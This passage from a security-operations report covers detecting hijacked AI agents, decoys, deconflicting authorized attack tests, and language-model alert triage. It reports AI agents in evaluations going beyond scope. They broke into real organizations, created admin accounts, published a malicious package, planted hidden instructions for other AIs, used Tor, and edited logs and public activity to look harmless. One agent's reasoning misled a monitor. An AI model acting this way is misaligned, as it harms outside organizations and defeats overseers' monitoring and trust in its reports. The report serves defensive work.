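Tracing the source of the content didn't help either. In 13 of the pairs, the content came from a file, so provenance records, which track which process did what to which file, could show whether the agent had read that file before writing. They showed that it had in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 harmless runs. In the other eight pairs, the content arrived in a message or over the network, so there was no file to trace. The provenance records were accurate, but they gave attacks and legitimate updates the same attribution.

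Chen and colleagues also tested detectors on 55 attacks and 60 separate harmless runs. Three of them show the range of results:

| What the detector looks for | Attacks found, of 55 | Harmless runs flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the agent's files | 52 | 32 |
| Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 | 58 |
| Unusual size or timing of changes, using a decision tree | 15 | 3 |

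The first detector flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent updated its own files, and no other harmless runs. The decision tree raised far fewer false alerts but could assess only 23 of the attacks, and the table counts the other 32 attacks as missed. Even the tree's 5 percent false-positive rate would produce 50 false alerts a day at a company with 1,000 daily agent runs.

These rates are rough. The 60 harmless runs repeat 20 tasks, all on a simplified version of one agent. The experimenters also carried out 20 of the attacks directly instead of persuading the model to carry them out, because they wanted to test defenses once an agent had been hijacked.

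Blocking changes to the agent's memory file had a similar problem. Three Linux protections stopped all six methods the team tried, but they also stopped approved updates. Chen and colleagues suggest sending updates through a trusted program that approves or rejects them. That would separate updates from the agent's other work, but the program would still need a way to detect harmful ones.

### Decoy accounts and files

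A decoy is a fake account, password, file or server that nobody needs for their work. Touching one triggers an alert no matter who appears to be responsible, so decoys can catch a stolen credential or a hijacked agent that passes every identity check.

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organization SANS, recommended using decoys liberally. The AI agents' reconnaissance in that intrusion appeared as weak signals, each too minor to escalate. Lee argues that AI agents can't easily tell a real credential or system from a fake one, so decoys would slow them down and give defenders much stronger evidence. This is expert judgment, not a test result, and Lee discloses that he co-wrote the incident review that makes the same recommendation.

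Even when intrusions are rare, a decoy can produce a much higher share of real alerts than the speed rule. Suppose harmless software triggers a decoy once a month, and the decoy catches half of all intrusions. With one intrusion every 100 days, the company gets about 3.3 false alerts and 0.5 real ones over those 100 days. About one alert in eight is therefore real, compared with one in 5,000 for the speed rule at the same attack rate. The decoy misses more intrusions, but the team spends almost no time on its alerts.

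The result depends on harmless contacts being rare, but some authorized programs, such as Liongard's inventory tool, are designed to contact everything. How often these programs cause false positives depends on which kind of contact raises the alert.

| Contact with the decoy | Authorized software that may do the same |
|---|---|
| Listing a decoy account | Inventory tools |
| Connecting to a decoy server | Inventory tools and vulnerability scanners |
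| Reading a file that contains a fake password | Backups, antivirus software and coding agents |
| Logging in with the fake password | Attack tests, and coding agents looking for a way around an error |

Logging in with a planted password is the least ambiguous of these signals. A backup program copies the file containing the password every night but has no reason to log in with it. If a coding agent does, there may be no attacker, but the agent's owner should know that it used a credential nobody gave it. To reduce false alarms, the company can exempt its inventory tool from the alert on listing accounts and keep the login alert with no exemptions.

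Placement determines how many intrusions a decoy catches. A fake administrator password on a build machine may attract an intruder who is searching for credentials, but an intruder who already has a working key may never look for another. In the attacks that Chen and colleagues studied, the hijacked agent could do damage just by changing its own memory file, without touching a decoy.

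## Running authorized attack tests and security agents without hiding real intrusions

Authorized attack tests are the hardest automation to tell from an intrusion because a good test is designed to copy as many of an attacker's traits as it can. For example, a login with a planted password may come from a tester the company hired to look for passwords. A backup program shares only a few traits with an attacker, and only by coincidence.

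The tests differ in how many decisions they leave to the software. A vulnerability scanner connects to every machine in an address range and checks for known weaknesses. Attack simulation software runs a fixed list of attack steps, often every night, to see whether the right alerts fire. An AI penetration tester chooses its own steps, so nobody can list its actions in advance.

### Tools that testers and intruders share

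Security Arsenal's *Anthropic's Fourth Claude Opus 4.6 Breach* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells penetration tests, includes a Sigma rule for detecting AI-driven intrusions. The rule flags cases where a network scanner, such as nmap, and a tool for stealing passwords or running remote commands, such as mimikatz or PsExec, both appear within two minutes. Its "falsepositives" field lists authorized penetration tests and vulnerability scans, and includes advice for analysts to check alerts against change windows and the scanners' service accounts.

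As published, the rule would probably never fire, because it requires one process record to match both lists of names and a process has only one name. An engineer could fix this by rewriting it as a sequence rule, but it would then flag hired testers as well as intruders, since both scan a network before trying passwords on it.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a May 2026 campaign against its own systems in which the attackers relied heavily on agents (METR, 2026). METR learned from a tip that it was a target. The attackers tried stolen passwords on login services, scanned newly deployed services and tried to phish staff. An AI penetration tester working for METR might have done much the same.

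Official guidance asks testers to make their attacks resemble real intrusions. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which covers tests of financial companies, calls for testing on live production systems. The bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) has testers combine the techniques of several real groups that might attack the company. If the defenders would easily recognize those techniques, the testers can invent new ones.

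The company's authorization separates a test from an attack, and it covers only certain systems, actions and times. Activity outside those limits is unauthorized even if it comes from the testers' own machines.

### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI's alerts before and during the July 2026 incident show that responders can correctly identify a test and still miss that it has exceeded its limits. The dates and findings come from OpenAI's technical report.

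| Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a port sweep in the research environment | An authorized hacking evaluation, whose agents were using an internal software server to exchange messages and reach other machines | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July: the same server had failed after sustained agent activity | An unauthorized account and add-ons that could run commands, signs of an administrator-level compromise | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
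| 19 July: unusual identity-related calls | Agents in another run of the evaluation were behind the calls | Stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion |

Once the responders traced the port sweep to an evaluation, they knew that no outsider was behind it and which run they could stop. Scanning ports is normal in a hacking test, but they didn't yet know whether the run was staying within its limits. The server was there to supply software packages, so agents that used it to pass messages and reach other machines had already gone beyond what the evaluation's designers intended.

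The server itself held stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had created two administrator accounts on it on the evening of 26 June, but the responders reported finding an unauthorized account only on 5 July. If they had listed the server's new accounts while investigating the port sweep, they might have discovered the compromise eight days earlier.

OpenAI let its hacking evaluations resume on 7 July, after repairs to the server, when its incident response leaders still didn't recognize the significance of the agents' message exchange. The compromise of Hugging Face's production systems, on 11–13 July, fell between the second and third alerts. Even the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realized its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some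 stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI now expects responders who receive an urgent alert about an agent to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This suits tests well, because pausing a test rarely harms customers, whereas isolating a production server might.

The new policy would have stopped the June run only if responders had to show that a run was within its limits before dismissing an alert as a false positive. They had identified the run as an evaluation, so if that were enough to clear the alert, the run would have continued.

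### Tests that reached outsiders

Other testers have had similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In the tests, Claude had to find hidden text on a fictional network. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations.

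In one case, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. In another case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's web application.

These were real intrusions for the three organizations, because Anthropic and its testing partner could authorize attacks only on their own test systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the activity. If an analyst at one of them had traced it to a testing company, recognizing the company's name might have reassured the analyst, but it would not have shown that anyone had permission to attack the organization.

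A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth case, from January 2026. None of the prompts in the four cases stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic's first account suggested that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its later experiments gave this idea mixed support.

When Anthropic reran parts of the attack on the company with the matching name and added clues that nobody had authorized it, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But in a simulated task that Anthropic designed so that it could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent.

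A company should therefore enforce the scope as well as write it down. A firewall can let the test machines reach only the listed targets. An attempt to connect to anything else then triggers a useful alert that the connection was outside the test's scope.

A testing agent's own explanation is weak evidence of whether a test has reached a real system, so analysts should check the network records. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be mainly operational failures, partly because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased and that Claude had acted recklessly. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitors when the company tested that monitor on the Mythos 5 case.

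The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded quickly when one of its own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an alert on 28 July 2026 about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

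AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so outside connections alone would not have been suspicious. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that Tor stood out because an agent with legitimate access shouldn't need it. Responders can look for such oddities in any test by comparing what the agent did with what the task required.

The alert still came about three days after the first actions outside the test's scope. AISI eventually found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. It had relied on general security monitoring and is now adding monitoring that follows each test as it runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organization disclosed further cases on the same day.

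### A procedure for recognizing a test

Deconfliction is the process of telling a test from a real attack. Under TIBER-EU, a small control team inside the company manages the test. The ECB asks testers to tell this team before they start which infrastructure, domain names, email addresses and file hashes they will use, as far as they know. The test plan also contains a schedule, the allowed and forbidden techniques, and contact details for every tester.

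A company can put the same information in a form that its monitoring system can check. Suppose it runs an AI penetration tester against its online shop for a week:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The shop's 60 servers, with no changes to customer data |
| Source | Two test machines and one account created for the test |
| Time | Monday 09:00 to Friday 17:00, including nights |
| Marker | A run number in every web request |
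| Contact | A tester and an employee who can answer within ten minutes at any hour |

The monitoring system compares each alert with all the entries that apply. Partial matches are often the most important:

| Alert | What doesn't match | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A test machine scans a shop server on Tuesday | Nothing | Label the alert as a test |
| A test machine scans the payroll server on Tuesday | Target | Pause the test and investigate |
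| An unlisted machine guesses passwords on a shop server on Tuesday | Source | Treat it as an attack |
| The test account logs in to a shop server on Saturday | Time | Disable the account until somebody explains the login |

The rules keep firing throughout the test, and the label only moves matching alerts out of the urgent queue. An exception would save the same work but hide which attack steps the company can detect, and learning this is a main reason it is paying for the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests searching the logs after a test for attack steps that left records but weren't detected. It also asks defenders to support their account with evidence such as ticket numbers and alerts.

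An intruder who sees a fixed marker in a request can copy it, so a signature on each request is safer. An ordinary Windows login also has no obvious place for a marker. The source address no longer identifies test traffic if it leaves through a gateway that other employees share.

File hashes are a poor way to identify an AI penetration tester's activity because the tester may write new scripts during the test. A log of every command, with its time and target, is more useful because the contact can look up the activity behind an alert. The agent must not be able to edit this log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, although the attempts it observed didn't affect the records its monitors used. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

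The contact has to be available at night, because a test can run longer than a working day. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The contact also has to answer within minutes, because a typical intruder can reach another machine in about half an hour.

The analyst's question to the contact needs to be specific, such as whether the tester's agent logged in to a particular server at 14:05 and whether the plan allowed it. If the analyst asks only whether a test is under way, the contact can truthfully say yes while an intruder is active on the same network.

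After the test, the company should disable the account and remove everything the testers left behind. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how the agency's testers got into an organization through a web shell, a script for running commands on a web server. The web shell was left over from an earlier program in which outsiders could report weaknesses, and an intruder could have found it too.

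### Announcing a test or keeping it secret

If the SOC knows about a test in advance, its analysts waste less time, but the company doesn't learn how they would respond to a real intrusion. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) therefore states that nobody outside the control team should know about the test. If the company improperly reveals details to its defenders, the authorities may refuse to certify the test.

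Two CISA tests show what a company can learn this way. According to the GRC Report, one organization's SOC never detected the testers, even though they compromised several workstations and gained extensive control of the network. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the other organization's SOC isolated all three of the first compromised machines within 20 minutes, so the testers had to continue from access the organization gave them. Labeling the activity as a test would have made both results meaningless.

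Defenders who aren't told about a test may think the attack is real and shut down critical servers or call the police. The control team therefore has to monitor their response and step in before it harms the business or involves outside parties unnecessarily. The ECB estimates that the team's leader spends 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the 14 to 15 weeks of active testing, or 140 to 450 hours in total, and that other members each spend 8 to 16 hours a week.

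The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) offers several options when defenders detect part of a secret test. The control team can freeze the test until the defenders relax, or explain the detection with a cover story, such as a local penetration test. The cover story keeps the test secret, but it may also teach analysts to dismiss a real intrusion as a test.

If the test can no longer be kept secret, it can continue as "catch-and-release". The defenders report each suspicious sign to the testers, who confirm or deny that it is theirs. If it is, the defenders can release the machine or account they had isolated. If a real attack happens at the same time, the control team may reveal the test so that the defenders can tell the two apart.

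For most companies, whether to tell the SOC about a test probably depends on how often it runs. A secret test once a year is worth the disruption. Attack simulation software that triggers 60 alerts every night would take five hours of analysts' time a day at five minutes per alert, so the SOC should know about it and label its alerts. The company can still keep an occasional simulation secret to check that analysts investigate unlabeled alerts properly.

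Frequent tests also get analysts into the habit of dismissing real intrusions as tests. If a company simulates an intrusion every night and faces a real one every 100 days, an analyst who assumes that each apparent intrusion is the simulation will be right about 99 percent of the time but will miss the real intrusions that the SOC exists to catch. Continuous testing, which OpenAI is working toward with its own models, makes the problem worse because a test is always under way, so analysts can't use the time of an alert to rule out a test.

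CISA combines secrecy and openness in a different order from catch-and-release. Its testers first imitate an attacker to measure how long they can stay on the network unnoticed, then work with the defenders on the weaknesses they found. This gives the company a realistic result before the testers help it tune its rules.

### A real intruder behind normal test traffic

A real attack can pass for testing even without a formal exception, as happened at METR. In March 2026, an attacker stole an access key for public AI models from a researcher's cloud machine and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

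METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to large evaluations and to error messages about exceeding usage limits, many of them spurious. The internal dashboard didn't show rejected requests to everyone. METR also received the credits for free, so nothing naturally limited its spending, and it couldn't set a limit on that kind of key.

Heavy use was normal for METR, so volume alone would have been a weak signal. A better check would subtract the usage of known evaluations from each key's total. If a key used $40,000 in a day and scheduled runs accounted for $12,000, somebody would have to explain the other $28,000. METR eventually discovered the theft in much the same way, when it recognized that the increase didn't belong to any evaluation.

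METR has since added spending alerts where possible and started monitoring for unusual use of keys. It also worked to eliminate "noise" alerts. Spurious errors may each take little time to dismiss, but at METR they helped staff get used to the signs of misuse.

### The security team's own AI agents

Security teams increasingly use their own AI agents to investigate alerts and sometimes act on them. These agents need access to many machines, and much of their work resembles an intrusion.

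| Task | What it leaves in the logs | Rules it may trip |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the same sign of attack on many machines | Short remote sessions, reads of files and process lists | Breadth rules and rules for remote commands |
| Opening a suspicious file | An unfamiliar program, perhaps contacting a malicious server | Rules for malware and command and control |
| Isolating a machine | Changes to network settings or a command to the endpoint software | Rules for tampering with defenses |
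| Installing an urgent patch | A remote login, a command shell and a download | Sequence rules |

An agent may also trigger a rule by contacting its language model. Security Arsenal published a rule that flags connections to AI companies from programs such as Python and PowerShell, and recommends applying it only to servers, which seldom need to make such connections. A security agent that runs in Python on a server is an exception. If it investigates 500 alerts a day and opens ten connections for each, it could match the rule 5,000 times a day.

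These agents can create work for themselves. Suppose each investigation triggers r new alerts on average, and the agent investigates those as well. For r below 1, an initial 100 alerts become

100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the total is 200. With r = 0.9, it is 1,000, and with r at 1 or above, the total keeps growing. The monitoring system can prevent this by attaching the original case number to everything the agent does, so that alerts from an investigation join the existing case instead of starting a new one.

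A blanket exception for the security agent would also stop the loop, but it would cover far more than the exception for the monthly update. The update account needs access to 400 servers for two hours a month, while a security agent may need access to every machine at any hour. The agent is also likely to be busiest during a real intrusion, when its activity is easiest to confuse with the intruder's.

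An intruder who took over such an agent would gain its privileges as well as its exceptions. This is a realistic concern because the attacking agents in Balassone and colleagues' experiments often took over the defender's management tool. A security agent also has to read text that attackers wrote, including emails, scripts and log entries. In AISI's incident, the testing agent planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. An intruder could plant similar instructions in a file that a security agent is likely to open.

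Security automation can be vulnerable even if it doesn't use a language model. In the Mythos 5 incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package took credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into the company's database.

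The scanner was supposed to run unfamiliar code, so an alert on that alone would have been a false positive. Taking credentials was not part of its job, but an exception for everything the scanner started would have hidden that too. A company can reduce the risk by opening suspicious files on machines that hold no real credentials and can't reach the rest of the network. It can also leave a decoy password on those machines and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

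The company can also divide the agent's work among several accounts. One account can read from every machine but change nothing, another can only isolate machines, and a third can only install approved patches. Exempting the first account's searches from alerts then doesn't hide a change to a server. Alerts from the other two accounts can include the case number that justifies each action.

A speed rule is useful here too, because the agent is expected to isolate few machines. If it normally isolates two or three a day, the company can require a person's approval before it isolates more than ten in an hour. Ordinary work would rarely reach that limit, and an intruder who took over the agent could not use it to disconnect the whole company.

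## Deciding what to do with the alerts that remain

Baselines, exceptions, identity checks and test labels reduce the number of alerts, but an analyst still has to close, follow up or escalate the rest. The records may never show for certain whether an alert came from a real attack, so the analyst has to consider the consequences of a wrong decision as well as what probably happened.

### Five questions for each alert

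| Question | Where to look | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which program acted? | Parent processes, signature, source machine | Whether somebody has hijacked it |
| For whom did it act? | Account, agent identity, owner of the job | Whether that person knows what it did |
| Did anyone expect the task? | Ticket, pipeline run, test plan, the owner | Whether every action belonged to the task |
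| Did the action stay within the task? | Targets, data read, changes left behind | Whether missing records hide something |
| What harm follows if the answer is wrong? | Permissions, data and connections involved | How likely the harm is |

Each answer makes the next question more specific. An analyst needs to know whose task it was before asking whether it was expected. Analysts can be tempted to stop at the first reassuring answer, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026 when they identified a hacking evaluation and let it continue.

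The last question decides what to do when the others leave doubt. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, L the loss that acting now would prevent, and c the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose five minutes of an analyst's time costs $5 and one alert in 5,000 (0.02 percent) is real. Investigating is worthwhile if it prevents an average loss of more than $25,000 per real attack. Isolating a sales server might cost $20,000 in lost orders. Even if isolating it would prevent a $1 million loss, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 2 percent to justify doing so. The same alert can therefore justify checking the records, but not disconnecting the server unless those records raise the chance of an attack above 2 percent.

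Waiting for a person also gives an intruder more time to act. In the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a person who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks and had to do 76 reviews a day. The median delay was 28.7 minutes, about the same as the 29 minutes the average intruder needs to reach a second machine. Automatic containment based on a language model's verdicts took 8.9 minutes and needed six reviews a day, but it contained 17 attacks, and two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity.

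### A tunnel opened under Claude Code

Elastic describes a case from July 2026 that shows how little the first answers may settle. On a developer's Mac, command shells that Claude Code had started did the following:

1. They requested the login page of a public web address until it answered, then sent a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending. The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet.
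2. They started Cloudflare's tunnel program, which does the same thing through another service.
3. They installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start a program whenever the user logs in. One of them started a check every 60 seconds to see whether the tunnel still worked.
4. They searched the list of running programs for related processes.

Elastic's software had already been flagging VPN and tunnel programs on the Mac for three days, since 20 July. On 22 July, the number of alerts about programs started by AI tools jumped.

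Most of the evidence fits two explanations:

| Evidence | Harmless explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests to a login page | Waiting for a new tunnel to start working | Malware contacting its controller |
| A password sent through a free tunnel | Testing a login to the developer's own program | Using a stolen password |
| Status messages in Cyrillic | The language the user works in | A hint about the attacker's origin |
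| LaunchAgents | Keeping a dashboard available | Keeping access after a restart |

The program was Claude Code, with a valid signature, and it was running in the Mac user's session. Neither fact shows who wrote the instructions. The user may have asked for remote access to a dashboard, or the agent may have read hidden instructions in a file.

To find out whether anyone expected the task, the analyst has to ask the user. The analyst should ask whether the user runs a local program that reports spending, and whether they asked for it to be reachable from outside after every login. "Were you using Claude Code?" is too general, because the answer is yes whether or not anyone expected the task.

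The fourth question needs evidence from the machine itself. Elastic's records didn't include the options used to start the Cloudflare tunnel, so they don't show which local port became public. Exposing the dashboard's port may have matched the request, but exposing a port for remote control of the Mac probably went beyond it.

Closing the tunnel interrupts a dashboard for an hour if the activity was legitimate, whereas leaving it open gives an intruder a way back in if it wasn't. The analyst should therefore save the LaunchAgents and the process records, close the tunnel and then wait for the user's answer. Stopping the tunnel program isn't enough, because a LaunchAgent may start it again. Somebody should also change the password, which is now in the telemetry in plain text.

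Elastic recommends treating such a case as severe even if it looks like a developer's improvised admin work, and recording both explanations when the evidence supports both. It also warns against relying on the domain's reputation. Security tools often flag the domains of free tunnel services because attackers abuse these services, but many developers use them too.

None of Elastic's rules covered the whole sequence. Separate rules fired on the network connections, the LaunchAgents and the process search. An analyst who received the three alerts separately could have found a plausible benign explanation for each.

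### How false alarms change judgment

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is the best-known study of how analysts see this problem, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still cites it. The 2022 study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured false-positive rate. Analysts' perceptions still matter, because an analyst who expects an alert to be false has less reason to look closely.

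Recent surveys suggest that many teams can't look closely at every alert. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of security operations centers couldn't keep pace with their alerts. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian article on AI investigators, cites a survey of 1,450 specialists by the security vendor Vectra AI. The respondents' organizations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63 percent unaddressed.

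The average probably overstates the load at a typical company. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* describes a survey of 250 professionals in which only a little over a quarter of organizations received more than 500 alerts a day. Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, paid for that survey, and all of these figures are self-reported.

Respondents to the same survey said an investigation takes 75 minutes on average, far longer than the few minutes a quick check takes. At that rate, investigating even 50 alerts a day would take about eight people working full shifts. Most teams therefore have to give most alerts a quick check or none at all. Two in five respondents had disabled or considered disabling a detection rule because they couldn't keep up with its alerts.

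Analysts who do look at the alerts may still miss an attack. After 400 harmless alerts from the monthly update, they may stop reading the details that would reveal an attack, such as a server that isn't on the update list.

### The 3CX alerts that customers dismissed

Users and vendors can dismiss a real attack even after security software has stopped it. In March 2023, attackers got malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of phone software with more than 600,000 customers. According to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, the app loaded two malicious files. The hidden code then tried to download icon files containing the addresses of the attackers' servers.

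TechTarget reported that SentinelOne's endpoint software detected and blocked 3CX's app for about a week. Customers began asking about the alerts on 3CX's forum on 22 March. Moderators there appeared to treat the alerts as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to contact that company. Goodin (2023) reports in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that some customers also judged the alerts false and created exceptions, which removed a block that was working.

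3CX checked SentinelOne's alerts before dismissing them, according to its chief executive's interview with The Register, reproduced in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). The team looked the app up on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The result was clean, as was a second check a few days later. The team concluded that SentinelOne was wrong, partly because such alerts weren't unusual for internet phone apps. It recognized the breach only after another security company, CrowdStrike, supplied the details.

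A clean result from VirusTotal meant only that the other products didn't recognize the file as malicious. That is weak evidence against a detection like SentinelOne's when attackers have just altered a legitimate program, and repeating the same check added little.

The first three triage questions all had reassuring answers. The program was 3CX's own signed app, it ran for an employee, and the company had installed it on purpose. Only the app's behavior was suspicious, because it fetched server addresses hidden in icon files, which a phone app has no obvious need to do. Lifting the block let the attackers in, whereas keeping it would only have left customers without the desktop phone app for a few days.

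### When an AI calls an attack harmless

An AI's verdict can reassure analysts in the same way. Antipov introduces the article with the claim that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without it. The claim probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which reports a ratio of 2.7. That experiment covered phishing emails, not network intrusions.

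Bono, who works at Microsoft, gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent. A control group of 52 saw no AI output. The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono altered some verdicts to see how analysts would handle mistakes. Each queue contained one malicious email whose verdict he had changed to harmless.

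| Type of email | Analysts who saw the AI's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI says harmless | 46% missed it | 17% missed it |
| Harmless, AI says harmless | 14% wrongly flagged it | 35% wrongly flagged it |
| Harmless, AI says malicious | 54% wrongly flagged it | 48% wrongly flagged it |

Each analyst saw only one email of the first type, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. That difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller one in the last row could be. Analysts checked the AI's judgment when it labeled an email malicious, but were much more willing to accept it when it labeled an email safe.

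Each queue also held 19 harmless emails that the AI correctly called harmless, and analysts who saw the AI's verdicts wrongly flagged about four fewer of them than the control group did. In this experiment, the verdicts prevented about 14 false alarms for every additional missed attack, a ratio that would be worse with a less accurate AI.

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the AI considers harmless, because they mostly agree with it. Skipping those emails and having the AI sort the queue let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But when the AI wrongly labeled attacks "harmless", analysts who saw that verdict still caught 54 percent of them, and nobody would catch these if the AI closed the emails without review.

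The design of a triage screen may affect how often people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. A screen that closes an alert with one click but asks for a written reason to keep it open would create the same incentive.

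People and AI can also disagree because they use words differently. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security operations center, found seven tickets that the assistant called malicious and analysts closed as benign. Only one was a clear AI error, in which the assistant connected a harmless address lookup to malware that appeared only in the alert's reference links. In other tickets, analysts chose "benign" because the traffic had already been blocked, so a ticket closed as benign may still involve a real attack that did no harm.

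### What language models miss when they triage alone

Canale tested using a language model to decide which alerts reach a person. The model received alerts from rarity-weighted fusion, along with the underlying events and information about the people and devices involved. Fusion had detected 39 attacks over a day and a half of scored activity.

| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
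|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Flash-Lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4, able to search for more evidence | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

Without limits or searches, the models closed about 90 percent of the false positives, but also hid 31 to 44 percent of the attacks that fusion had found. The number of closed alerts doesn't measure how many attacks were hidden, because an attack often causes several alerts and stays visible as long as one remains open. Flash-Lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, which left 17 attacks with no open alert.

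Every event the models cited was in the material. Their mistakes came from misjudging those events, so checking their citations would not have caught the mistakes. Plausible claims that an activity was authorized can also mislead such a model.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines how these mistakes arise. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and had an AI agent investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, by searching the logs itself. They tested five common ways of organizing the agent's reasoning, and it missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts, depending on which one it used.

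Many errors followed a search that found nothing. In those cases, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. 3CX's team drew a similar conclusion from VirusTotal. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong name, checked the wrong hour or needed a log that never arrived.

Asking the agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. When reviewing, the agent often reinterpreted evidence it had already seen instead of looking for more.

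Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, a second runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal, and a fourth acts as judge. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order more searches. The system missed only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts. These rates imply that about a dozen of the escalated alerts were harmless.

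The test was unusually easy in that two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the new system did. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing how agents go wrong than for predicting how often they would miss a stolen password or a hijacked build job.

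*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a much better result for a single agent, which missed only 14 of 475 real attacks and rejected 73.4 percent of the false positives. But attacks made up 60 percent of that test. If 10,000 harmless alerts arrive in a day, the same rejection rate leaves 2,660 for people to read, which takes more than 220 hours at five minutes each.

AI can also help analysts investigate the remaining alerts. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC*, analysts using a product from Dropzone AI finished investigations 45 to 61 percent faster, with 22 to 29 percent higher accuracy. Analysts can get this benefit without letting the AI close alerts.

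### A fixed limit on what the model may close

Canale recommends setting in advance which alerts the model may close. Rare, severe signals go straight to an analyst, as does any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9. The rest go to the model, which may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90 percent.

In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, so only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and all 25 attacks still reached analysts. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but at least one other alert stayed open for each attack because the system also raises alerts on linked accounts and devices.

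Zero losses in 25 attacks is encouraging but weak evidence. By the rule of thumb for rare events, the true loss rate could be as high as 12 percent. In three new simulated periods, the model hid four attacks. Two were of types the designers had not used when tuning the rules.

The limit works mainly by keeping most detected attacks away from the model. It can't help with attacks that the detectors miss. The complete system found only 14 of 81 attacks of types left out of the tuning, compared with 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types.

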